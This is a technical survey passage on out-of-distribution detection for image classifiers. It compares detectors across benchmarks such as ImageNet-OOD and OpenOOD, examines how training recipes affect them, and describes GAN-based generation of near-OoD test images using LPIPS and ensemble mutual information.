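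Some of this advantage may come from CLIP's training images, which were collected from the internet and probably included many sketches, paintings and cartoons. An image that is shifted relative to ImageNet-1k may therefore be similar to many that CLIP was trained on.

In *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) adapt the text prompts of a vision-language model. They sample image vectors from a Gaussian for each class, then adjust one set of prompts for the ID classes and another for everything else. They report beating existing methods on near OoD by 15.26% and 18.88% in two full-spectrum benchmarks. All of these results date from 2023, and newer models such as SigLIP2 and DINOv3 may do better.

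### Do detectors respond to appearance or to class?

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD*, a test set that makes it harder for a detector to succeed just by detecting a change of source. Its 31,807 images of 637 classes come from ImageNet-21k, which used the same collection process as ImageNet-1k.

They removed the ImageNet-1k classes and every class above or below them in WordNet. They also removed all living things, because WordNet's biological categories are inconsistent. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can distinguish from the ID ones. This ruled out "aqualung", since nearly all of its pictures show scuba divers, an ImageNet-1k class. Finally, they spent six hours removing mislabelled images. The resulting set is cleaner than most earlier ones but contains no animal classes, so it can't test whether a detector notices an unfamiliar animal.

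One experiment used networks with random, untrained weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so a detector that uses it should have an AUROC of about 50% on any OoD set. On ImageNet-OOD, the results were close to 50%. But the detectors tended to flag blurred images from ImageNet-C as OoD and to accept noisy ones as ID, which can only be a response to appearance. Together, these results support the claim that ImageNet-OOD has little shift in appearance, at least of the kind that random networks pick up.

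Their main experiment used 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k. The next table gives the average AUROC when the ID images came from ImageNet-R or ordinary ImageNet-1k and the new classes came from ImageNet-OOD. They scored the detectors twice on each pair of sets, once on rejecting new classes and once on rejecting wrong answers. KNN measures the distance to nearby training images in feature space.

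| Detector | ImageNet-R: new classes | ImageNet-R: wrong answers | ImageNet-1k: new classes | ImageNet-1k: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.0% | 76.1% | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| MaxLogit | 40.4% | 68.9% | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 38.9% | 66.4% | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| ViM | 35.9% | 67.1% | 79.8% | 82.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 37.8% | 58.4% | 64.8% | 65.9% |
| KNN | 36.9% | 52.7% | 59.3% | 55.0% |

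On ImageNet-R, the MSP is slightly worse than guessing at separating known classes from new ones, but fairly good at separating the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. Both results use the same images and scores and differ only in what counts as success.

Every detector in the table rates images from ImageNet-R as less familiar, on average, than photographs of new objects. With ImageNet-Sketch as the ID set, KNN's AUROC was 26.3%, so it scored a sketch of a known class as less familiar than a new object in almost three quarters of pairs.

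MaxLogit is 0.7 points better than the MSP at finding new classes among ordinary ImageNet images but 2.8 points worse at finding wrong answers. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky traced this to the misclassified ID images. The two detectors ranked the ImageNet-OOD images almost identically, but MaxLogit gave higher scores to ordinary images that the classifier got wrong. That improves the result when any image of a known class counts as ID, but a safety monitor should give those misclassified images lower scores.

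On OpenImage-O, whose images come from outside ImageNet, ViM was 4.3 points better than the MSP at finding new classes, and MaxLogit was 3.3 points better. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM's advantage disappeared and MaxLogit's shrank to 0.7 points. This suggests that the larger gains came partly from differences between the sources, although the two test sets also contain different classes.

### Is a change of style larger than a change of class?

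Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky conclude that detectors are more sensitive to changes in appearance than to changes in class. The table alone doesn't establish this, because a cartoon of a familiar object may differ more from an ordinary photograph than a photograph of a new object does, and we have no common unit for measuring the two kinds of change.

They tried to allow for this with a separate network, trained without labels on a different collection of images. They used this network's features to measure the distance from each image in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD to the closest ImageNet-1k image. They divided each dataset into 100 groups of images at similar distances and calculated each detector's AUROC for each group. At similar distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct (which limits unusually large feature values) still detected ImageNet-R images better than ImageNet-OOD ones. Regression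 lines fitted to the two datasets had clearly different intercepts for all three detectors.

This is better evidence, but it depends on how one network measures distance. A network with a different sensitivity to style could place the same cartoon closer to or further from the photographs.

Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich lowered the classifier's confidence in the correct label only from about 100% to 98%, but it affected some detectors much more. The original image scored higher than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images with all four detectors (MSP, energy score, ViM and ReAct). The zoomed image still scored higher than 95.3% of them with the MSP, but only 83.7% with the energy score and about 61% with ViM and ReAct.

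All 13 networks were convolutional and trained only on ImageNet-1k, so these results may not carry over to large pre-trained transformers.

### Altered copies of the test images

*Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou, 2022) creates shifted images by altering existing test sets. Its datasets, CIFAR-10-R, CIFAR-100-R and ImageNet-30-R, contain the original test images and two groups of altered copies. The first group uses five ordinary alterations, including rotations, a flip and a colour change, and the second uses 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. CIFAR-10-R has 50,000 copies in the first group and 950,000 in the second.

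Their task differs from the ones above. The detector learns a single class, such as airplanes, and must accept altered airplanes while rejecting the other nine classes. The results are averages over all the classes. The Generalizability Score (GS) is the change in AUROC when the altered images join the ID side:

$$\text{GS} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{with altered images}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{original}}.$$

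A score of zero means the alterations did no harm. The table gives results on CIFAR-10-R, with the GS in brackets, for a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training image using features from networks pre-trained on ImageNet.

| Network | Original images | With ordinary alterations | With corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.2% | 83.6% (−6.6) | 82.5% (−7.7) |
| ResNet-152 | 89.5% | 68.4% (−21.1) | 70.5% (−19.0) |
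| ViT-B/16 | 94.9% | 80.2% (−14.7) | 84.6% (−10.3) |
| ViT-L/16 | 99.3% | 93.9% (−5.4) | 92.6% (−6.7) |

The two ResNets score almost the same on the original images but differ by 15 points when the images have the ordinary alterations. The largest transformer, ViT-L/16, loses at most 6.7 points. On ImageNet-30-R it loses less than 0.1 points, but its pre-training on ImageNet probably covered all 30 classes.

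In a smaller test with airplanes as the known class, adding copies rotated by 90 degrees reduced the AUROC of CSI from 89.82% to 52.12%. CSI learns partly by telling images apart from their rotated copies, so it had in effect been trained to fail this test. Whether that is a fault depends on the use. A detector that checks screws on a conveyor belt should accept a good screw lying sideways, but if a camera suddenly starts delivering sideways images, flagging them may reveal a problem with the camera.

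Khazaie and colleagues also scaled each feature vector to length 1, as Mahalanobis++ does. This raised the AUROC with ordinary alterations from 68.4% to 90.9% for ResNet-152 but made almost no difference for ViT-L/16.

The GS can be misleading on its own. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50% on both tests, which gives it a perfect GS of zero. A detector can also improve on both tests and still get a worse GS. Scaling the features of ResNet-50 raised its AUROC from 90.2% to 95.0% on the original images and from 82.5% to 84.1% with corruptions, but its GS fell from −7.7 to −10.9.

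Researchers who alter images automatically also assume that the original labels still apply. Guérin and colleagues ask whether one of their heavily brightened images of a dog still counts as a dog, and the same doubt applies to images with the strongest corruptions.

### Which target suits which use?

The full-spectrum target is the right one for finding new classes. If a wildlife project sends flagged photographs to a biologist to find unknown species, every flagged photograph of a known species that is merely blurred wastes the biologist's time. The same target suits a system that collects examples of new classes for later training.

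A safety monitor should reject wrong answers, whatever caused them. In the chest X-ray benchmark, a detector should accept images from another hospital only if the classifier still diagnoses them correctly, which an AUROC for new classes doesn't measure. A developer can check this by labelling some images from the new hospital and comparing the classifier's answers with the labels. The MSP is a sensible detector to start with, since it was the best at detecting wrong answers in all five comparisons by Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky. With video, a monitor can also look for errors without modelling the training distribution. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes one that looks for labels that change or objects that disappear from one frame to the next.

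Flagging any change makes sense for maintenance. A hospital would want to know that a scanner's settings had changed even if the classifier was still accurate. But this usually means checking many images at once. Guérin and colleagues suggest calling a set of images OoD when the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a limit the user chooses. The alarm would then apply to a day's or a week's images as a group.

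Some systems need more than one of these. A self-driving car should respond differently to fog, an unknown animal and a misread road sign, but it can't distinguish them using a single familiarity score with one threshold.

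## Does the best detector on one test set win on the others?

Papers that introduce a detector usually show it beating earlier ones on a few pairs of datasets. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) checked whether such wins carry over to other pairs. They trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and tested them with seven OoD sets. They excluded pairs of identical datasets and two pairs with heavy class overlap, which left 16 pairs. They ran MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on all 16 with fixed settings, so no detector was tuned on OoD images.

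By AUROC, the Mahalanobis detector beat the MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs and ODIN on 12. But when Tajwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a tenth of the training images, it beat ODIN on only three. The table gives the AUROC for four of the pairs, first with the full training set and then with a tenth of it.

| ID and OoD data | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 86.7 → 77.8% | 85.6 → 79.0% | 89.7 → 72.7% |
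| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 95.0 → 60.5% | 95.7 → 55.5% | 95.1 → 89.7% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 78.1 → 61.0% | 78.5 → 62.0% | 75.3 → 55.3% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 80.7 → 55.8% | 81.2 → 52.8% | 88.1 → 82.3% |

With less training data, the Mahalanobis detector drops from first to last of the three detectors on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, yet on CIFAR-10 against SVHN it leads ODIN by 34 points. A count of wins gives that lead the same weight as a lead of 0.1 points. Six of the 16 pairs have SVHN as the ID data, and on those ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector differ by at most 0.8 points with the full training set. Another weakness is that six pairs use the resized LSUN and Tiny-ImageNet images, in which Tack and colleagues had found resizing noise.

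Tajwar and colleagues attribute the drop to the covariance matrix. The last layer of a ResNet-34 has 512 features, so the matrix has 131,328 separate entries, which must be estimated from only 5,000 images when a tenth of CIFAR-10 is used. Their own detector, POD, measures plain distances to 20 training images per class, without a covariance matrix. It beat the Mahalanobis detector on four pairs with the full training set and on ten with the smaller one, which supports their explanation. However, the smaller training set also reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.75% to 82.21%.

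Tuning can also change which detector scores higher. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN with the full training set, the Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN by 88.1% to 81.2%, but choosing the settings on OoD images put ODIN ahead by 96.2% to 94.3%.

### Why confidence and distance can disagree

Two small artificial datasets show how a detector can go from perfect to useless without a bug in the code. Each has two ID classes and a group of OoD points in a plane, and a linear classifier classifies every ID test point correctly.

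In the first dataset, the ID classes are clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the OoD points lie around (6.5, 6.5). The classifier's boundary runs roughly halfway between the two classes. The OoD points lie beyond the second class, about three times as far from the boundary. A linear classifier becomes more confident with distance from its boundary, so it is more confident about every OoD point than about any ID point, and the MSP has an AUROC of 0%. Using the distance to the nearest training point as the OoD score gives an AUROC of 100%.

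In the second dataset, the OoD points lie between the two ID classes, close to the boundary. The classifier assigns them low confidence, so the MSP scores 100%. But one class has a few stray training points right beside the OoD group, so the distance to the nearest training point scores only 32.5%.

The result for distance depends on how distance is measured. When Tajwar and colleagues replaced the distance to the nearest training point with the average distance to each class, the strays hardly mattered and the AUROC rose from 32.5% to 100%. The examples prove that neither confidence nor distance is always the better signal, but they don't show how often the features of real networks resemble those in either example.

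### A common protocol

Papers disagree partly because they use different classifiers, test sets and tuning. OpenOOD is an attempt to remove these differences. Its first version, released in 2022, mostly used small datasets, and some of the OoD classes it supplied for training also appeared in the test. Version 1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, supports 40 methods and has standard tests for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1k.

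All post-hoc detectors run on the same trained networks. Developers choose a detector's settings on validation images, whose OoD classes differ from those in the test set. The same rule applies to methods that train on outliers. This prevents the most obvious leak, but some validation and test images still share a source. For ImageNet-1k, for instance, both sets include photographs from OpenImage-O, so tuning might adapt a detector to the look of that source.

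Each benchmark has a near and a far group of OoD sets. For the CIFAR datasets, Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by content, with other objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. For ImageNet, they grouped the sets by how well detectors performed, so the near group is harder by definition.

The table gives the AUROC of five post-hoc detectors. ASH removes the weaker values from the feature vector and rescales the rest before computing the energy score.

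| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1k, near | ImageNet-1k, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03% | 90.73% | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| KNN | 90.64% | 92.96% | 71.10% | 90.18% |
| ASH | 75.27% | 78.49% | 78.17% | 95.74% |
| ViM | 88.68% | 93.48% | 72.08% | 92.68% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80% | 92.20% | 76.99% | 86.38% |

On the near-OoD test sets, KNN ranks first of 20 post-hoc detectors with CIFAR-10 but 15th of 19 with ImageNet-1k, while ASH rises from 16th to first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that inconsistent evaluation is partly why no detector wins on every test set. That can't be the whole reason, because these results all follow one protocol.

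The comparison between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1k changes several things at once, including the network (a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1k). The two ImageNet-1k columns are a cleaner test, since the network and the ID images stay the same. ViM is 14th on the near group and third on the far group, while relative Mahalanobis is fourth on near and 14th on far. (The full-spectrum test changes the order again.)

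### What an average can hide

With ImageNet-1k, relative Mahalanobis is 4.9 points better than ViM on near OoD and 6.3 points worse on far OoD. Averaged over the two groups, relative Mahalanobis scores 81.7% and ViM scores 82.4%, so someone who saw only the averages would think the two detectors perform about equally well.

The number of test sets of each kind can also decide the winner. The AUROC values below are invented.

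| Test set (invented) | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Far set 1 | 96% | 88% |
| Far set 2 | 94% | 86% |
| Near set | 62% | 78% |
| Average | 84% | 84% |

If the benchmark's builder adds a second near set with the same results as the first, A averages 78.5% and B averages 82.5%. If the builder instead adds a copy of far set 1, A averages 87% and B averages 85%, although neither detector has changed. An average is a fair summary only if the mix of test sets resembles the mix of unfamiliar images the detector will receive in use, and nobody knows that mix in general.

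### The training recipe matters too

Most comparisons of detectors on ImageNet use one standard ResNet-50. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-1k with different recipes. The recipes included many ways of altering the training images, adversarial training (training on images with small changes designed to fool the network), contrastive learning and longer training. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each network, using eight OoD sets: the five in OpenOOD's ImageNet-1k test, plus MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the artificial images from NINCO.

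They ranked the 21 detectors on each network and averaged the ranks. To check that the differences weren't due to chance, they used the Friedman test. With $k$ detectors, $N$ networks and an average rank of $\bar R_j$ for detector $j$, its statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left(\bar R_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2.$$

If the ranks were random, every average would be close to 11 and the statistic would be around 20, but it was 468. So some detectors are better on average, but even the best, SCALE, had an average rank of 5.15. SCALE rescales the features much as ASH does.

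GRAM came next, at 6.54. It checks whether the relationships between features in several layers match those seen in training. Its position is surprising because it ranks only 16th of 19 in OpenOOD's ImageNet-1k results, on both near and far sets. Krumpl and colleagues used a different version of the code, which follows GRAM's original design more closely, so a detector's rank may depend partly on how it was programmed. Their test sets and networks also differ from OpenOOD's, so the code may not explain the whole difference.

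Krumpl and colleagues also divided the variation in AUROC among its sources. The category of OoD data (near, far, extreme or artificial) accounted for 34.22%. The interaction between recipe and detector accounted for 21.05%, far more than either recipe or detector alone. An interaction means that a detector does better or worse with a certain recipe than their separate averages would predict. When the near sets, on which all the detectors perform poorly, were left out, the interaction's share rose to 33.4%.

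### How a recipe changes the scores

Label smoothing is a common part of modern recipes, and its effect on logits is easy to calculate. Ordinary training asks for a probability of 1 for the correct class, so the loss keeps falling as the correct logit moves further above the others. Label smoothing typically sets aside 10% of the probability and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by

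$$\log \frac{0.9001}{0.0001} \approx 9.1,$$

and the network has no reason to go higher. Familiar images that would have had very large gaps now collect around the same value, which some unfamiliar images may reach as well.

MixUp has a similar effect. It trains the network on blends of two images with blended labels, such as 60% dog and 40% truck, which teaches it to give less confident answers. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong training recipes of this kind, including MixUp and CutMix (which pastes part of one image into another), narrowed the range of the largest logits and compressed the features. ID and OoD images then overlapped more.

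Performance dropped most for detectors that rely on logits or on unusually large feature values. ReAct, for example, caps large feature values, which helps when ordinary training produces such values for OoD images, but a different training recipe can remove that pattern. ASH, SCALE and ReAct each had their best or nearly their best results with the standard recipe, on which their developers had probably tested them. ASH also used a standard ResNet-50 when it ranked high on ImageNet-1k in OpenOOD.

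Distances and feature statistics depend less on the absolute size of these values. GRAM scored an average of 1.74 points lower with the other recipes than with the standard network. fDBD, which measures how far an image's features are from the classifier's decision boundaries, scored 2.17 points lower.

New training recipes don't always hurt logit-based scores. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, AugMix raised the near-OoD AUROC on ImageNet-1k by 1.5 points for the MSP and 4.0 points for ASH. With ImageNet-200, RegMixup, which adds blended images to ordinary training, raised the MSP's AUROC from 83.34% to 84.13% but lowered ASH's from 82.38% to 79.38%.

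### Does higher accuracy bring better detection?

Accuracy affects some detectors directly. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, the AUROC is a weighted average over the ID images it gets right and those it gets wrong:

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{right}} + (1-a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}.$$

For the MSP, Krumpl and colleagues report 90.72% with correctly classified ID images and 67.70% with misclassified ones. At an accuracy of 76% this makes 85.2%, and at 80% it makes 86.1%, if nothing else changes. For GRAM the two values are 89.67% and 89.66%, so a more accurate classifier gains nothing in this way. (GRAM is also useless for finding wrong answers among ID images, with an AUROC of 50.03% compared with 84.75% for the MSP.)

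In practice the recipe changes the other terms as well. Up to the standard network's accuracy of 76.19%, more accurate networks tended to detect out-of-distribution images better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level the correlation was −0.082, which is close to zero and suggests that extra accuracy stops helping on average, though Krumpl and colleagues describe the pattern as a rise followed by a fall. Some detectors, such as SCALE and ReAct, do clearly get worse.

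Even the rise may not be due to accuracy itself, because most of the less accurate networks had adversarial training. The network with the strongest adversarial training had an accuracy of 54.55% and an average AUROC of 70.62%, compared with 75.90% and 88.90% for the same procedure without adversarial changes. Adversarial training could have lowered accuracy and AUROC in separate ways.

Vaze and colleagues found their strong correlation by comparing different architectures, so their more accurate networks could also differ in size and design. Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture fixed, and their result agrees better with the weaker relationship that Li and colleagues found among the more accurate classifiers.

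### Different winners for different networks and distances

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier varied the network, the training method and the distance of the OoD data together. They trained VGG-13, a convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a pre-trained vision transformer. The ID data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 larger ones, and TinyImageNet. They trained VGG-13 in three ways. The first used the ordinary classification loss and added a separate output for confidence, the second gave the network hints when its confidence was low, and the third allowed it to abstain for a penalty.

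They sorted the OoD sets into near, mid and far groups by measuring their distance from the ID images in CLIP's feature space, rather than judging by eye. SVHN was mid for the CIFAR datasets and far for TinyImageNet. Three versions of CLIP gave mostly the same order, but the groups still depend on CLIP's measure of similarity.

The study compared 22 detectors by AURC and AUGRC, using only correctly classified ID images in the OoD tests. After a Friedman test, it compared the detectors in pairs to find the group statistically tied with the winner, but didn't correct for the number of comparisons. There are 231 pairs, so about 12 would look different at the 5% level even if all the detectors were equally good. A correction could add detectors to a winning group but not remove any, so a detector's absence from the next table is weaker evidence than its presence.

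| OoD data | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, MaxLogit | No single type of detector |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

CTM compares an image's features with the average features of each class, and NNGuide combines the energy score with the image's similarity to training images. The reconstruction and residual scores measure how much of an image's features lies outside the patterns common in the training data. pNML estimates how much the prediction could change if the network were also trained on the test image.

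For VGG-13, scores based on logits did best on OoD images close to the in-distribution data, and scores based on feature geometry did best on more distant ones. The transformer didn't follow this pattern, but we can't attribute the difference to architecture alone, because the transformer was pre-trained and VGG-13 was not. The choice of test sets is also a weakness, since they include the resized LSUN images that OpenOOD excludes for their artefacts.

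### Can one predict the winner?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trace the difference to neural collapse. Late in training, the features of each class often move closer to their average, the class averages spread out evenly, and the classifier's weights line up with them. A class average then describes its class well, which suits CTM. On one of their measures of misalignment, where zero is perfect alignment, VGG-13 scored between 0.03 and 0.13 and the transformers scored between 0.85 and 1.27.

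They used eight such measurements to predict which detectors would work well on a new network, without using any OoD images. They trained the predictor on VGG-13 networks, then used it to shortlist about eight of the 22 detectors for each of a set of ResNet-18 networks. They scored each shortlist by how far its best detector fell short of the best of all 22. This shortfall was between 55% and 80% smaller than that from always using CTM, the strongest fixed choice.

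But a shortlist of eight detectors has eight chances to include a good one, while CTM is a single detector. It is fairer to compare the shortlist with random shortlists of eight.

| Average shortfall in AUGRC | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always CTM | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Predicted shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Measured this way, the improvement is between 36% and 65%. On other networks (47 ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers), random shortlists did about as well as the predictor's. The predictor also doesn't help a user choose one detector from the shortlist.

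For networks with heavily regularized training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend either detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN, GRAM and relative Mahalanobis, or a test on the network itself. They base this recommendation mainly on ResNet-50. A stable detector can still be mediocre. KNN, for example, ranked 15th on near OoD in OpenOOD with a standard ResNet-50.

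## How can a GAN generate near-OoD and shifted samples?

Most of the test images described so far are photographs that somebody had to find and check, or altered copies of photographs. Mukhoti and colleagues instead use generative adversarial networks (GANs) to generate near-OoD and shifted images from the training set alone. They add terms to the training objective that control how an image looks and whether it shows a known class.

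### How a GAN learns

A GAN consists of two networks with opposite goals. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ receives an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training set. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, define the contest as

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

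The discriminator is trained to raise this value by giving real images a high probability of being real and generated images a low one. The generator can affect only the second term, which it lowers by making images that the discriminator classifies as real. Training alternates between one or more discriminator updates and one generator update.

Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes generated images from real ones, so the generator's loss, $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$, is almost flat. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest that the generator maximize $\log D(G(z))$ instead. When $D(G(z))$ is 0.01, this objective is 99 times as steep as the original loss.

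For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_{data}(x) + p_g(x)},$$

where $p_{data}$ is the distribution of real images and $p_g$ that of generated ones. An image that is four times as likely under $p_{data}$ as under $p_g$ gets a value of 0.8. If the two distributions are identical, every image gets 0.5.

Goodfellow and colleagues prove that training reaches this point if the networks are flexible enough and the discriminator is optimal at every step. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the proof depends on convexity and doesn't apply to real networks, which learn by adjusting their weights. A generator can also collapse and produce nearly the same image from many values of $z$. A test set made by such a generator would contain far less variety than its size suggests.

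A perfect GAN would reproduce the distribution of its training data, so its images would be no use as OoD test samples. To get OoD images, one has to push the generator away from that distribution.

### GAN images as training data

Researchers first did this to train detectors. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, penalized a classifier for confident answers on outliers, much as outlier exposure does. They took the outliers from a GAN whose generator minimizes

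$$\beta \, \mathbb{E}_z\big[\text{KL}\big(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, p(y \mid G(z))\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The first term measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$, so it favours images on which the classifier is unsure. The second is the usual GAN loss, which keeps the images close to the training data. Together they should produce images at the edge of the training distribution.

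An experiment with points in a plane shows why the edge matters. When Lee and colleagues scattered 100 outliers over a square with sides of 100 units, the classifier stayed overconfident in the area around its two classes. When they scattered 100 outliers over a square with sides of 40 units instead, the classifier was confident only on the classes themselves and unsure everywhere else, even in the rest of the larger square.

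They then trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and used the MSP to detect photographs from LSUN. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the network rejected 14.0% of LSUN images after ordinary training. With real house numbers from SVHN as the training outliers, it rejected 99.8% of house numbers but only 10.5% of LSUN images. With GAN outliers, it rejected 39.1% of LSUN images. When SVHN was the ID data, GAN outliers raised LSUN rejection from 46.3% to 98.9%, and real CIFAR-10 outliers raised it to 100.0%.

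Lee and colleagues emphasize that the GAN version trains only on ID images. However, they chose its settings using 1,000 images from each OoD dataset, so the OoD data was not really unknown.

Neal and colleagues, in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (2018), start from a real image. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes the method, an encoder $E$ first converts a training image $x$ into a code. A search then looks for a nearby code $z$ that minimizes

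$$\lVert z - E(x) \rVert_2^2 + \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(G(z))}\Big),$$

where $f_i$ is the classifier's logit for class $i$. The first term keeps the new image similar to the original. The second is small only if every logit is strongly negative. With ten classes it is 0.07 when all the logits are −5, but about 5 if one of them rises to 5. The resulting images serve as examples of an extra "unknown" class when training a new classifier.

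*A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) considers this more effective than the earlier G-OpenMax method, which did not improve results on natural images because plausible unknown classes were hard to generate. *Recognition Awareness* (2021) calls it a conjecture that such images lie just outside the ideal class boundaries.

Kong and Ramanan's *OpenGAN* (2021) trains a discriminator to separate known from unknown images, while a generator makes fake unknown images to fool it. They pick the final model using a validation set, which probably matters a lot because a discriminator at the theoretical optimum gives every image a score of 0.5 and can't tell known from unknown.

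The generator in *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning* (2021) closely resembles the one Mukhoti and colleagues use for near-OoD samples. It minimizes the usual GAN loss plus a term that is low when another classifier labels the generated image "unknown".

Mukhoti and colleagues use generated images to test detectors rather than train them, so the quality of each image matters more. If some training outliers are poor, researchers can still test on real photographs whether the detector improved. But a supposedly near-OoD test image that shows an ordinary cat contaminates the test set as a mislabelled photograph would.

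### Perceptual loss: how different do two images look?

A pixel-by-pixel comparison would miss some obvious changes, since blurring alters an image visibly but changes its pixel values only slightly. Mukhoti and colleagues use LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a measure that Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built from the features of a trained network. To compare two images $x$ and $x_0$, one proceeds as follows:

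1. Run both images through a convolutional network trained on another task, usually ImageNet classification.
2. Record the outputs of several layers. With VGG16, as *AEROBLADE* (2024) explains, these are the five convolutional layers just before the pooling layers, which shrink the image.
3. At each position in a layer, treat the values of all the channels as a vector and scale it to length 1.
4. Subtract one image's vector from the other's, multiply each channel by a learned weight, and add up the squares.
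5. Average over all positions in the layer, then add the results for all the layers.

As a formula,

$$d(x, x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\lVert w_l \odot (\hat y^l_{hw} - \hat y^l_{0hw}) \big\rVert_2^2,$$

where $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of layer $l$, $\hat y^l_{hw}$ and $\hat y^l_{0hw}$ are the scaled vectors at one position, $w_l$ holds the channel weights, and $\odot$ means multiplying channel by channel.

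The weights come from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64 × 64 pixel patch and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. On average over six test sets, people agreed with each other 73.9% of the time. Unweighted VGG features matched people's choices 67.0% of the time, compared with 63.2% for pixel differences.

Mukhoti and colleagues say that LPIPS computes the cosine distance between features, but the formula they print is

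$$\mathcal{L}_{LPIPS}(x_1, x_2) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \big\lVert f^l(x_1) - f^l(x_2) \big\rVert_2^2,$$

which is a squared difference with no scaling to length 1 and no weights. The two agree only if the vectors already have length 1. For unit vectors $a$ and $b$ at an angle $\theta$, $\lVert a - b \rVert^2 = 2(1 - \cos\theta)$, which is twice the cosine distance.

Without the scaling, the formula can order pairs differently. Suppose a layer has one position and two channels, and all the weights are 1.

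| Features of the two images | Formula as printed | Original LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) and (6, 8) | 25 | 0 |
| (3, 4) and (4, 3) | 2 | 0.08 |

The first pair differs only in the strength of the response, which LPIPS ignores. $f^l$ most likely stands for features that have already been scaled and weighted, since Mukhoti and colleagues say they use LPIPS with a VGG network. But implementing the printed formula literally would give a different loss, which the shifted-image generator could raise just by making the features stronger.

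LPIPS also has limits as a measure of appearance. Its features come from a network trained to recognize objects, so a low LPIPS partly reflects similar content, even though Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly to keep people's judgements from depending on what the pictures showed. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) questions the need for deep features. It cites evidence that the features of better classifiers can be worse at matching human judgements, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found a positive correlation (0.64) between classifying well and matching those judgements.

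### Semantic loss: do the networks disagree?

To judge whether an image shows a training class, Mukhoti and colleagues use an ensemble of $T$ classifiers trained on the ID data. They calculate the mutual information (MI), which is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{MI}(x) = H\!\left[\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, \theta_t)\right] - \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} H\big[p(y \mid x, \theta_t)\big].$$

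Here $H$ is the entropy and $\theta_t$ are the weights of network $t$. MI is high when the networks give confident but conflicting answers. The next table shows MI for two networks and two classes, calculated with natural logarithms.

| Network 1 | Network 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
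| (0.95, 0.05) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
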